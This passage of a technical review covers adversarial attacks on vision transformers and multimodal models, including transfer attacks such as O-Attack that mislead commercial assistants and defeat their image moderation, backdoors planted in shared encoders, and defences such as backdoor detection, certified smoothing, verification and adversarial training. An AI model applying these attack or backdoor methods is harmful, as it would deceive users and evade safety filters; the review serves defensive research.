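| Encoder | Frozen, new head only | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
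|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA, which keeps the original weights, gave little protection. Full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks, even though the architecture and starting weights were the same. A better attack might still work after full fine-tuning, since this one wasn't specifically designed to transfer and, as the group notes, fails when the image is resized or flipped.

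They also tested whether attacks transferred among 18 ViTs. All except the DINOv2 models were trained on ImageNet, so many pairs shared both a design and training images. Transfer was still rare and followed no clear pattern, though it was more likely between models of different sizes trained by the same method.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, varied the surrogate, the public encoder the attacker uses to make the adversarial picture. The target was always LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. A separate vision-language model judged whether LLaVA's caption still fitted the original picture, and the figures are the shares of captions it rejected.

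| Surrogate | Relation to LLaVA's encoder | Older attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Same model | 38.4% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Same training method, other weights | 21.0% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | Also learned from captions | 24.6% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | Learned without captions | 16.4% | 19.6% |

All four surrogates are ViTs, so the architecture can't explain the differences. Attacks worked best when the surrogate had the same weights as the target's encoder. Training the surrogate on captions seems to have helped too, but using another CLIP model instead of SigLIP made no consistent difference. The attacks made with DINOv2 may have had almost no effect, but we can't tell because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the judge rejected captions of unaltered pictures.

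The effect of shared weights is clearer when we compare targets. An older attack made on CLIP ViT-L/14 succeeded 97.0% of the time against OpenFlamingo, which contains that encoder, but only 22 to 27% of the time against BLIP-2, Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which don't. It succeeded 41.8% of the time against LLaVA, which uses a version of the encoder trained further on 336-pixel images, so its weights may not have matched the surrogate's exactly. OpenFlamingo is also a weak model, which probably makes it easier to fool. It misclassified 54% of clean pictures in another test.

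None of these tests includes a CNN, but a test by Silva and colleagues does. They made adversarial images using CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tried them on three other models that match images with captions. Two of these, ALBEF and TCL, also have ViT image encoders but were trained differently from CLIP. The third was a CLIP model with a ResNet-101, which is a CNN, so it shared the ViT-B/16 model's training but not its architecture.

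| Target | Image encoder | Correct caption not ranked first | Correct image not ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ViT | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| TCL | ViT | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | CNN | 6.4% | 8.6% |

The CNN was about as easy to fool as the two ViTs. With SGA, an attack that alters captions as well as pictures, it was the easiest of the three to fool, at 11.2% on the first measure against 3.9% for ALBEF and 6.4% for TCL. If a shared architecture were the main cause of transfer, the CNN should have been the hardest to fool. However, the rates are low, and the experiment didn't test transfer from a CNN to ViTs.

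### From public encoders to commercial models

Attacks can transfer between models that don't have identical weights, so closed models are vulnerable even when their encoders are private. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses CLIP models to make universal perturbations and reports that they transfer across models and tasks. Attacks tailored to each picture now work on most leading commercial systems.

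Zhang and colleagues' method uses a captioning model to describe the picture, then concentrates the changes in the regions that match the description. It targets these regions because different encoders attend to different backgrounds but usually rely on the main object. With three CLIP surrogates and randomly varied inputs, the attack produced captions that did not fit the picture in 80.0% of cases for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4. The best earlier attack reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%.

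Some of that lead comes from a looser limit. The older attacks may change each pixel by at most 8/255, whereas the new one may change pixels by at most 8/255 on average. It spreads a fifth of this budget evenly and divides the rest in proportion to relevance, so a pixel with twice the average relevance may change by (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 × 2)/255 = 14.4/255. When the group spread the whole budget evenly, the new attack's success rate against LLaVA fell from about 55% to 48.8%, compared with 46.0% for the best older attack, and its lead against Qwen2.5-VL disappeared.

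The group also altered 100 chest X-rays, and it reports that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of them. Without the model's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, it is hard to tell how many of those errors the attack caused.

Making a model describe a particular different scene is harder than making it err. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, did this with an attack called O-Attack, again using three CLIP ViTs. Earlier attacks matched the altered picture to a target picture in the surrogate's last layer. O-Attack matches it in several late layers, and also moves it towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original. At each step it crops the pictures in ten random ways and switches off random parts of the surrogates. It then maximises

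mean − λ · variance

of the similarity scores over all surrogates and crops, with one such term for pictures and another for captions. The variance penalty favours changes that work everywhere. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.18, which gives 0.42 if λ is 1. Three scores of 0.55 give 0.55, so the attack prefers them despite the lower mean.

Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the altered picture and the target above 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changes to the picture could reach 16/255. M-Attack, in the middle column, is an earlier method that uses the same three surrogates.

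| Commercial model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 70.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 62.3% |

Among 14 other models, the attack's success rate ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6. Halving the size of the changes from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the average success rate on six of the commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

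The attack also got past image moderation. GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe pictures fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. At a high reasoning setting, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70%, perhaps because the model was reasoning about a scene it had already misread.

O-Attack seems to work this broadly because all these models have learned to recognise the same things. Common weights are an unlikely explanation, since the ten systems come from ten developers, and O-Attack beat M-Attack on all of them with the same surrogates, so M-Attack wasn't held back by lacking the right encoder. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's changes, they found outlines of objects from the target picture, whereas several older attacks had left irregular noise. One of the attacked models, Seed 2.0, described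 an altered image as a composite of scenes. At 16/255 the attacker may partly be drawing a faint second picture that any capable model can recognise, much as the jailbreak images that transferred best contained shapes like writing.

Captions also contribute. Without the caption terms, average success on the six models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. This fits the LLaVA results, where encoders trained with captions were better surrogates than DINOv2, and suggests that training matters more than architecture.

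O-Attack does not show whether the architecture matters, because all its surrogates are ViTs. OpenAI has released CLIP models with ResNet encoders, so the attack could be rerun with only those as surrogates. If the success rate stayed near 80%, attention would contribute little to it. Attacks on ordinary classifiers transfer well from ResNets to ViTs, which suggests that much of the success would remain.

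### Backdoors in a shared encoder

An attacker can also tamper with the encoder before others download it. One method fine-tunes the encoder so that any picture with a trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a picture the attacker chose. The backdoor still works after the user trains a clean head or attaches a clean language model, because it is in the encoder's features. The BadVision attack did this to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. When the trigger was present, the attacker's chosen concept appeared in 99% of captions.

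The user has neither the encoder's training data nor the trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a detector that needs only the suspicious encoder and the picture under test. It divides the picture into 256 squares, hides them one by one in random order, and computes an embedding at each stage, stopping once three quarters of the squares are hidden.

As a picture's content disappears, its embedding changes gradually if the picture is clean. A triggered picture's embedding hardly changes at first, because the trigger determines it almost completely, and then jumps when too little of the trigger is left. The detector sets a radius by multiplying the typical distance among the first five embeddings by a constant, then groups embeddings that lie within that radius of one another. If there is more than one group, it flags the picture as possibly containing a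 trigger.

| Attack | Encoder | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success, before and after | Clean performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
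| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's CLIP ViT-L | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% → 3.0% | 85.3 → 68.7 (CIDEr) |

The detector's false alarms are a serious problem. In these tests, 5% of pictures had a trigger. At that rate, if the CLIP ViT were given 1,000 pictures, the detector would catch about 48 of the 50 triggered ones and flag about 245 clean ones, so about five of every six alarms would be false. Triggers would be much rarer in ordinary use, so an even larger share of alarms would be false. With a larger radius, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more triggers. Detection on the CLIP ViT also failed completely when pictures were heavily compressed, to a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100.

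Huang and colleagues call the underlying effect "attention hijacking", but the detector worked nearly as well on CLIP's ResNet as on its ViT, and the ResNet-18 has no attention layers. Both kinds of encoder produce an embedding that a trigger can dominate. Doan and colleagues designed the earlier defence, dropping and shuffling patches, for ViTs, and its results depended more on the architecture. It caught 83.0% of triggered pictures with the CLIP ViT and 63.1% with the CLIP ResNet.

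### Hardening the encoder once for everyone

A defender can turn the task-agnostic attack around and train the encoder to resist it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues did this in *Robust CLIP* (2024). If φ₀ is the original CLIP image encoder and φ the new one, which starts as a copy, training minimises

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

where the maximum is over all pictures x′ within a permitted distance of x. At each step an attack looks for the change that moves the features furthest, and training then pulls those features back to where the original encoder puts the clean picture. This is adversarial training without labels or captions, so the result isn't tied to one task.

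A developer can swap the new encoder into LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without retraining the projector or the language model, because its features stay close to the old encoder's. Bommasani and colleagues had hoped for this kind of "choke point".

The hardened encoders are somewhat less accurate on clean images, and the loss grows with the size of the changes they are trained to resist. Some loss is to be expected if part of CLIP's accuracy comes from fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, since an encoder that doesn't use those patterns has less information for classifying images.

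The protection also has limits. Schlarmann and colleagues trained against changes of up to 2/255 or 4/255, while the attacks on commercial models used 8/255 and 16/255. A hardened encoder can still recognise text, so it offers no obvious protection against instructions written legibly in a picture. Full fine-tuning may also weaken the defence, which is stored in the encoder's weights, since it changed Pulfer's encoders enough to stop attacks made on the originals.

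## Certified defences: deleting tokens and bounding attention

The hardened encoders of *Robust CLIP* resist the attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues tried, but a better attack might still succeed. Several published defences against adversarial patches failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically against them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. One way to get such a proof is to take a vote over many altered copies of the input, an approach that began with images and later moved to text. Proofs about the attention layers themselves began with text classifiers and have since been extended to small image models.

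### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned any classifier f into a new classifier g that answers with the most common label among noisy copies of the picture:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every colour value. Suppose f gives its favourite class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than

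R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because an attack only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and a short move leaves most of the cloud where it was. The worst possible f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. With two classes, the top class then keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers that share from 90% to 61%, which still wins the vote, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to half. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from many samples, and the certificate holds with high probability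 rather than certainty.

These ImageNet results use the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that g classifies correctly with a guarantee.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A radius of 1 covers a change of 8 brightness levels in 1,000 pixels. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture by 8/255, a common limit in attack papers, gives a length of about 12. Turning one 16 × 16 patch from black to white gives a length of almost 28, so this kind of smoothing is no use against patches.

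The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a ViT as readily as to a CNN.

### Classifying a picture from strips

In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi adapted smoothing to patches by hiding most of the picture instead of adding noise. Their method makes one copy of the picture for every position of a narrow vertical strip, blacks out everything outside the strip, and has the classifier vote on each copy. A patch can change the votes only on copies whose strip it touches.

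A picture 10 pixels wide, with strips 2 pixels wide that wrap around at the edge, gives 10 copies. A patch 2 pixels wide covering columns 5 and 6 touches the strips that start at columns 4, 5 and 6, so it controls at most three votes. If the clean picture gets nine votes for "cat" and one for "dog", the attacker can reduce this to six against four, and "cat" still wins. If the clean vote is eight to two, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

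In general, a patch m pixels wide touches at most Δ = m + b − 1 strips of width b. Each vote it flips costs the leader one and gives a rival one, so the condition is

n_c > n_rival + 2Δ

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class and n_rival the number for the runner-up. For a 32 × 32 patch, about 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, and strips of 19 pixels, Δ is 50. The winner then has to lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes. The defender can count every copy, so this guarantee is certain and not merely probable.

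The method works only if the classifier can recognise an object from a 19-pixel strip. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) argued that ViTs are better suited to this than CNNs. A CNN has to process the blacked-out area too, and links the two ends of the strip only in its later layers. A ViT can drop the hidden patches, because position embeddings record where the remaining ones came from. With 16-pixel patches, a 19-pixel strip usually overlaps two of the 14 columns, so the model processes 28 patches instead of 196. Dropping the hidden patches hardly changed accuracy.

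They compared ViTs with ResNets of similar or larger size on ImageNet, using the same smoothing settings:

| Model, with 19-pixel strips | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, patch of 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Seconds per 1,024 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-Small | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 |
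| ViT-Base | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |

An undefended ResNet-50 scored 76.1% and took 0.67 seconds. Widening ViT-Base's strips to 37 pixels at test time raised its ordinary accuracy to 73.2%. Certified accuracy for a 2% patch stayed at 38.2%, even though the required lead grew to more than 136 votes, because the votes became more reliable. Using only every tenth strip cut the time to 3.2 seconds and lowered certified accuracy slightly, to 36.9%.

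The speed advantage comes from the architecture, but the accuracy gap may also come from how the models were first trained. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned downloaded models on strips. The ViTs came from DeiT, whose training includes random erasing and CutMix, while the ResNets were the standard versions from a public library. The ViTs may therefore have been trained on more partly hidden objects before fine-tuning.

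ViTs have remained the usual choice. *MRCert* (2026), which certifies pictures that may already contain a patch, uses one as its base model because ViTs give the best results in many certified patch defences. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies a weaker guarantee, that the right label stays among the model's top k answers. It tested ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide, the largest covering a quarter of the picture.

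### Hiding words instead of patches

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words. *SAFER* (2020) certified BERT against word substitutions by smoothing its predictions, but the defender had to know in advance which synonyms the attacker would use.

Hiding words avoids that problem. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to Cohen's and Levine's work on images. Its method, RanMASK, replaces randomly chosen words with BERT's placeholder for hidden words, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. BERT-style models suit this because they learned to fill in hidden words during pre-training.

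An attacker who changes words can choose any positions, whereas a patch has to occupy one connected area. If a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them and the attacker changes d, then the share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. Let p be the share of copies of the clean text that get the right label. The text is certified if

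p − βΔ > 0.5

β is the share of right answers among those clean copies that keep at least one of the positions under attack. These are the votes the attacker could destroy.

With 90% of its words hidden, each copy of a 40-word text keeps four. If the attacker changes five of the 40 words, Δ is 0.427. There are 91,390 ways to choose the four words, so Zeng and colleagues sampled 5,000 copies and accepted a 5% chance of error.

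The tests used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and film reviews sorted by sentiment (SST-2). The last column shows how many changed words the method could certify for at least half of the texts.

| Task | Words hidden | Ordinary accuracy | Changed words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| News topics | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
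| News topics | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| Film reviews | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 90% | 49.6% | None |

News articles tolerate heavy masking because many of their words indicate the topic. The sentiment of a short review can depend on one word, such as "love", and a model can't recover the sentiment when that word is masked in most copies of the review. Photographs are more like news articles in this respect, as MAE's heavy masking showed.

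The certificates are a little weaker than they sound, because β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over random positions, then used p in its place. An attacker might find positions where β is higher. Setting β to 1 would cover every choice. In the 40-word example with p = 0.9, this would certify four changed words instead of five.

RanMASK also helped against actual attacks. Under TextFooler, accuracy on the news articles was 55.1%, compared with 15.8% for an undefended RoBERTa. Some of this gain may come from the vote, which hides the gradual changes in score that TextFooler uses to guide its search. When RanMASK averaged the scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack was 42.7%.

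*RobustMask* (2025) applies smoothing to models that rank search results, using random masking to certify them. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to large language models, where certification takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated calls to the model.

### Bounding what attention can do

Smoothing builds a new classifier from many calls to an old one, whereas formal verification analyses a single network as it stands. The verifier starts with the set of permitted inputs, such as every vector within a distance ε of a word's embedding, and computes lower and upper bounds on each value the network computes from them. If the bounds guarantee that the correct class scores highest, no permitted input can change the label. If they are too wide to guarantee this, the model may still be safe, but the verifier can't prove it.

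*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for verifying the robustness of transformers, using small sentiment classifiers. Earlier verifiers handled networks that multiply changing inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and an altered word can change both at once.

Shi and colleagues enclosed each product between two flat planes. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then

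l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

When both numbers lie between 0 and 2, this reduces to 0 ≤ xy ≤ 2x. At x = 2 and y = 0 the product is 0, but the upper plane allows values up to 4. Each attention score is a sum of dozens of such products, so these errors accumulate.

The softmax loosens the bounds further because the numerator and denominator of each weight change together. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 4, 1 and 0, and each score can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted average, so it can't exceed 4, and its true maximum is about 3.25. A verifier that divides the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gets 13.59/1.10, or about 12.3. Shi's linear bounds are tighter than this, but they also lose part of the connection between numerator and denominator.

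The next layer starts from these widened limits and widens them again. The table shows the average certified radius for changing one word's embedding in restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. For comparison, the researchers tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label.

| Layers | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the label | Certified radius as a share of that distance |
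|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The models were about equally accurate, and the distance to a harmful word hardly changed, so the fall in the certified radius mostly reflects looser bounds. Some of the remaining gap could be real weakness, since a point between two words might fool the model even if no actual word does. Simple interval arithmetic did far worse, certifying a radius of less than a billionth at three layers. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly, and they removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation to keep the bounds manageable.

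### Tighter bounds

DeepT, the method in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), tracks how quantities vary together. It builds on zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1 (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026).

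Suppose a query entry is 1 + e and a key entry is 1 − e, where e is the same unknown number between −1 and 1. Bounding each entry separately puts both between 0 and 2, and their product between 0 and 4. Keeping e in both expressions gives a product of 1 − e², which can't exceed 1. DeepT extends zonotopes, which keep track of shared unknowns like e, to limits on the total length of a change, and adds rules for carrying zonotopes through dot products and the softmax.

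Bonaert and colleagues report certified radii 28 times larger on average than the previous best method's. Their tests included 12-layer transformers. They also certified long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) assess DeepT less favourably in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, saying that it is much faster than Shi's backward method but not tighter. Shi's paper describes several variants that differ in speed and precision, so the two groups may have meant different ones.

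Huang and colleagues improved the planes instead. In the example above, xy ≤ 2y is as valid as xy ≤ 2x, and so is any mixture of the two. Their verifier uses gradient descent to adjust the mixture for each product, aiming to make the final guarantee as strong as possible. On three-layer Yelp models, this raised the average certified radius from 0.130 to 0.142, but the maximum time for one check rose from 21 seconds to 100.

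Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, applied a similar mixture to deeper models than Huang's. They verified text classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. At six layers, certified radii were up to 3.6 times as large as with Shi's method. Each test still changed only one word's embedding, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

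### Verifying attention on images

The same mathematics applies to image tokens, but a picture usually has more of them than a short review, and an attacker can change them all. For image classifiers, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that if each score entering the softmax has a known range, the output is most extreme when every score is at one end of its range. With 197 tokens, there are 2¹⁹⁷ such combinations. But if the tokens are sorted by value, the maximum always comes from giving those above some cut-off their highest scores and the rest their lowest, which leaves only about 200 cases to check.

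In the three-token example, setting only the first score high gives 3.25, and setting the first two high gives 2.34, so the maximum is 3.25. No method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. The remaining slack comes from ignoring the links between different scores, and between scores and values. The method certified more pictures than earlier methods did, but it was tested on attention models for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, not on full-size ViTs on ImageNet.

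*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) aims to calculate robustness exactly instead of bounding it. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero and is easier to express as an optimisation problem. On a lane-departure warning task, the transformers were not necessarily more robust than simple fully connected networks.

Depth remains an obstacle even in tiny models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed bounds through a four-layer synthetic transformer one layer at a time. With a very small perturbation, the method certified 12.5% of queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Approximating all the preceding layers with a single linear function restored the certificates. However, the paper estimated the approximation's error from 30 sampled points, which could miss the worst case, so these certificates are weaker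 than a strict proof.

The table shows the scale these methods have reached, but not how strong their guarantees are. In some rows, the model and the change come from different tests.

| Method | Model | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding most of a picture | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | One patch, up to 112 × 112 pixels |
| Hiding words | RoBERTa | Any five words, for half of the news articles |
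| Bounding attention in text | Text classifiers with up to 12 layers | A small shift in one word's embedding, or synonyms for every word |
| Bounding attention in images | Small models on CIFAR-10 | Small changes to pixels |

### Open-ended text

All these guarantees apply to a choice among fixed labels. A chatbot can answer in countless ways, and two good answers rarely match word for word, so there is no obvious way to count votes. A defender could certify each next token as a separate choice, but every later choice depends on the earlier ones. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being certifiable, the chance that every token in a 200-token answer was certifiable would be only 13%.

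Hiding most of the input also works poorly for instructions. A news article's topic is still clear when 90% of the words are gone, but a request such as "translate this, but leave out the names" loses its meaning. Running thousands of masked copies through a large model for every answer would be slow and expensive.

These defences certify against too narrow a range of changes to cover most jailbreaks. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that verifiers such as Shi's and Bonaert's cover only substitutions, whereas real attackers also insert, delete and swap words. RanMASK counts the positions at which two texts differ, so inserting one word at the start can count as changing almost every word. The jailbreak strings of 2023 added many tokens at once.

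Verification also scales poorly to large language models, because its bounds weaken badly within a few layers and these models have dozens. It needs a precise statement to prove, such as "the right label scores highest", but nobody has a formula for "the answer is harmless". A developer could certify a separate classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe, but the proof would cover only the stability of its labels, not their correctness.

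Certified defences partly extend to systems that accept images, because pixels allow small continuous changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes work that applies randomized smoothing to the encoders of vision-language models. The survey finds that guarantees for the whole system, including how it combines text with images and follows instructions, are still mostly beyond current methods.

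## Adversarial training, from image classifiers to language models

Because certified defences are still so limited, developers who want a robust model usually use adversarial training, which offers no proof of robustness. It produced the hardened CLIP encoders and the DeiT and ResNet that tied in Bai's comparison. Since 2024, several groups have adapted it to protect language models from jailbreaks.

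### Training on the worst case

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, S for the set of permitted perturbations and E for the average over the training examples. The inner part searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed input.

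Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so each training step approximates it with PGD:

1. Take a batch of images x with labels y and start from a small random δ.
2. Repeat k times: δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y))), where Π brings δ back within the limit.
3. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with three steps takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

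A small linear classifier shows the effect. Its score is w · x, and its weights are (1, 1). The input is (1, 0.2), which should get a positive score. The attacker may change each entry by up to 0.3, so the worst case is (0.7, −0.1). With logistic loss and a step size of 1, one step of ordinary training moves the weights to (1.23, 1.05), while one step of adversarial training moves them to (1.25, 0.96). Like the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, the second entry helps to predict the label, but an attacker can reverse its sign. Adversarial training therefore reduces its weight.

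### A lighter recipe for vision transformers

The adversarial training objective worked for ViTs without changes, but the rest of their usual training had to change. DeiT had needed heavy augmentation to learn from ImageNet alone, so researchers at first kept that augmentation for adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) tested all 16 combinations of four heavy augmentations on 100 ImageNet categories. Training with none of them tied for the best robust accuracy, 39.2%, while training with all four gave 35.4%.

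They then changed the recipe step by step on the full dataset, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The model was XCiT-S12, a ViT variant whose attention mixes feature channels instead of tokens.

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-style recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + perturbations that grow over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
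| + ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Most of the gain came from lighter augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues think the attacks already make the task so hard that heavily distorted images use up the model's capacity without improving generalisation. Without attacks, the light recipe slightly lowered XCiT-S12's accuracy, from 80.5% to 79.0%.

The benefit extended beyond attention-based models. DeiT-S improved from 32.7% to 37.9%, and ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that had failed to train at all, reached 44.4%, higher than either transformer. Bai's tie at 35.5% therefore depended partly on the recipe, since a better one raised DeiT-S more than two points above that score.

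### Robust accuracy in 2026 and what it costs

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four strong models at the same limit of 4/255, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
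| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two largest models are nearly the same size, and under attack one classifies only 22 more pictures correctly than the other. All the models except the ResNet trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation, which complicates the advice to keep augmentation light. Debenedetti's models trained for about a third as many epochs. Longer training may let a model benefit from stronger augmentation, but neither group varied training length and augmentation separately.

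In July 2026, Bunzel listed a modified Swin-L as the most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same architecture, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. For some architectures, Bunzel deliberately used the original training recipe as the baseline even though an improved one existed, so the average gap is probably somewhat larger. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so current methods may do better.

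Robust models also still categorise pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of their four models confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, but exactly one of the two disagreeing models must match each choice, so their average agreement has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time on these images, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

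### A theory of overfitting in robust ViTs

Adversarial training often overfits, meaning that a model keeps improving on its training attacks while its resistance to new ones stalls or falls. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked out when a ViT can fit its training attacks almost perfectly and still resist new ones, which theorists call benign overfitting.

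Their model has one softmax attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In each artificial picture, one patch contains a signal vector μ that determines the class, and the other patches are random noise. The attacker can move each patch by a distance of up to τ. If the network is large enough and the signal strong enough, then with high probability

robust test error ≤ exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

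where d is the length of a patch vector, SNR compares the signal with the noise, and C is a constant. If the bound without an attack is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, an attack half as long as the signal raises it to e⁻², or about 14%.

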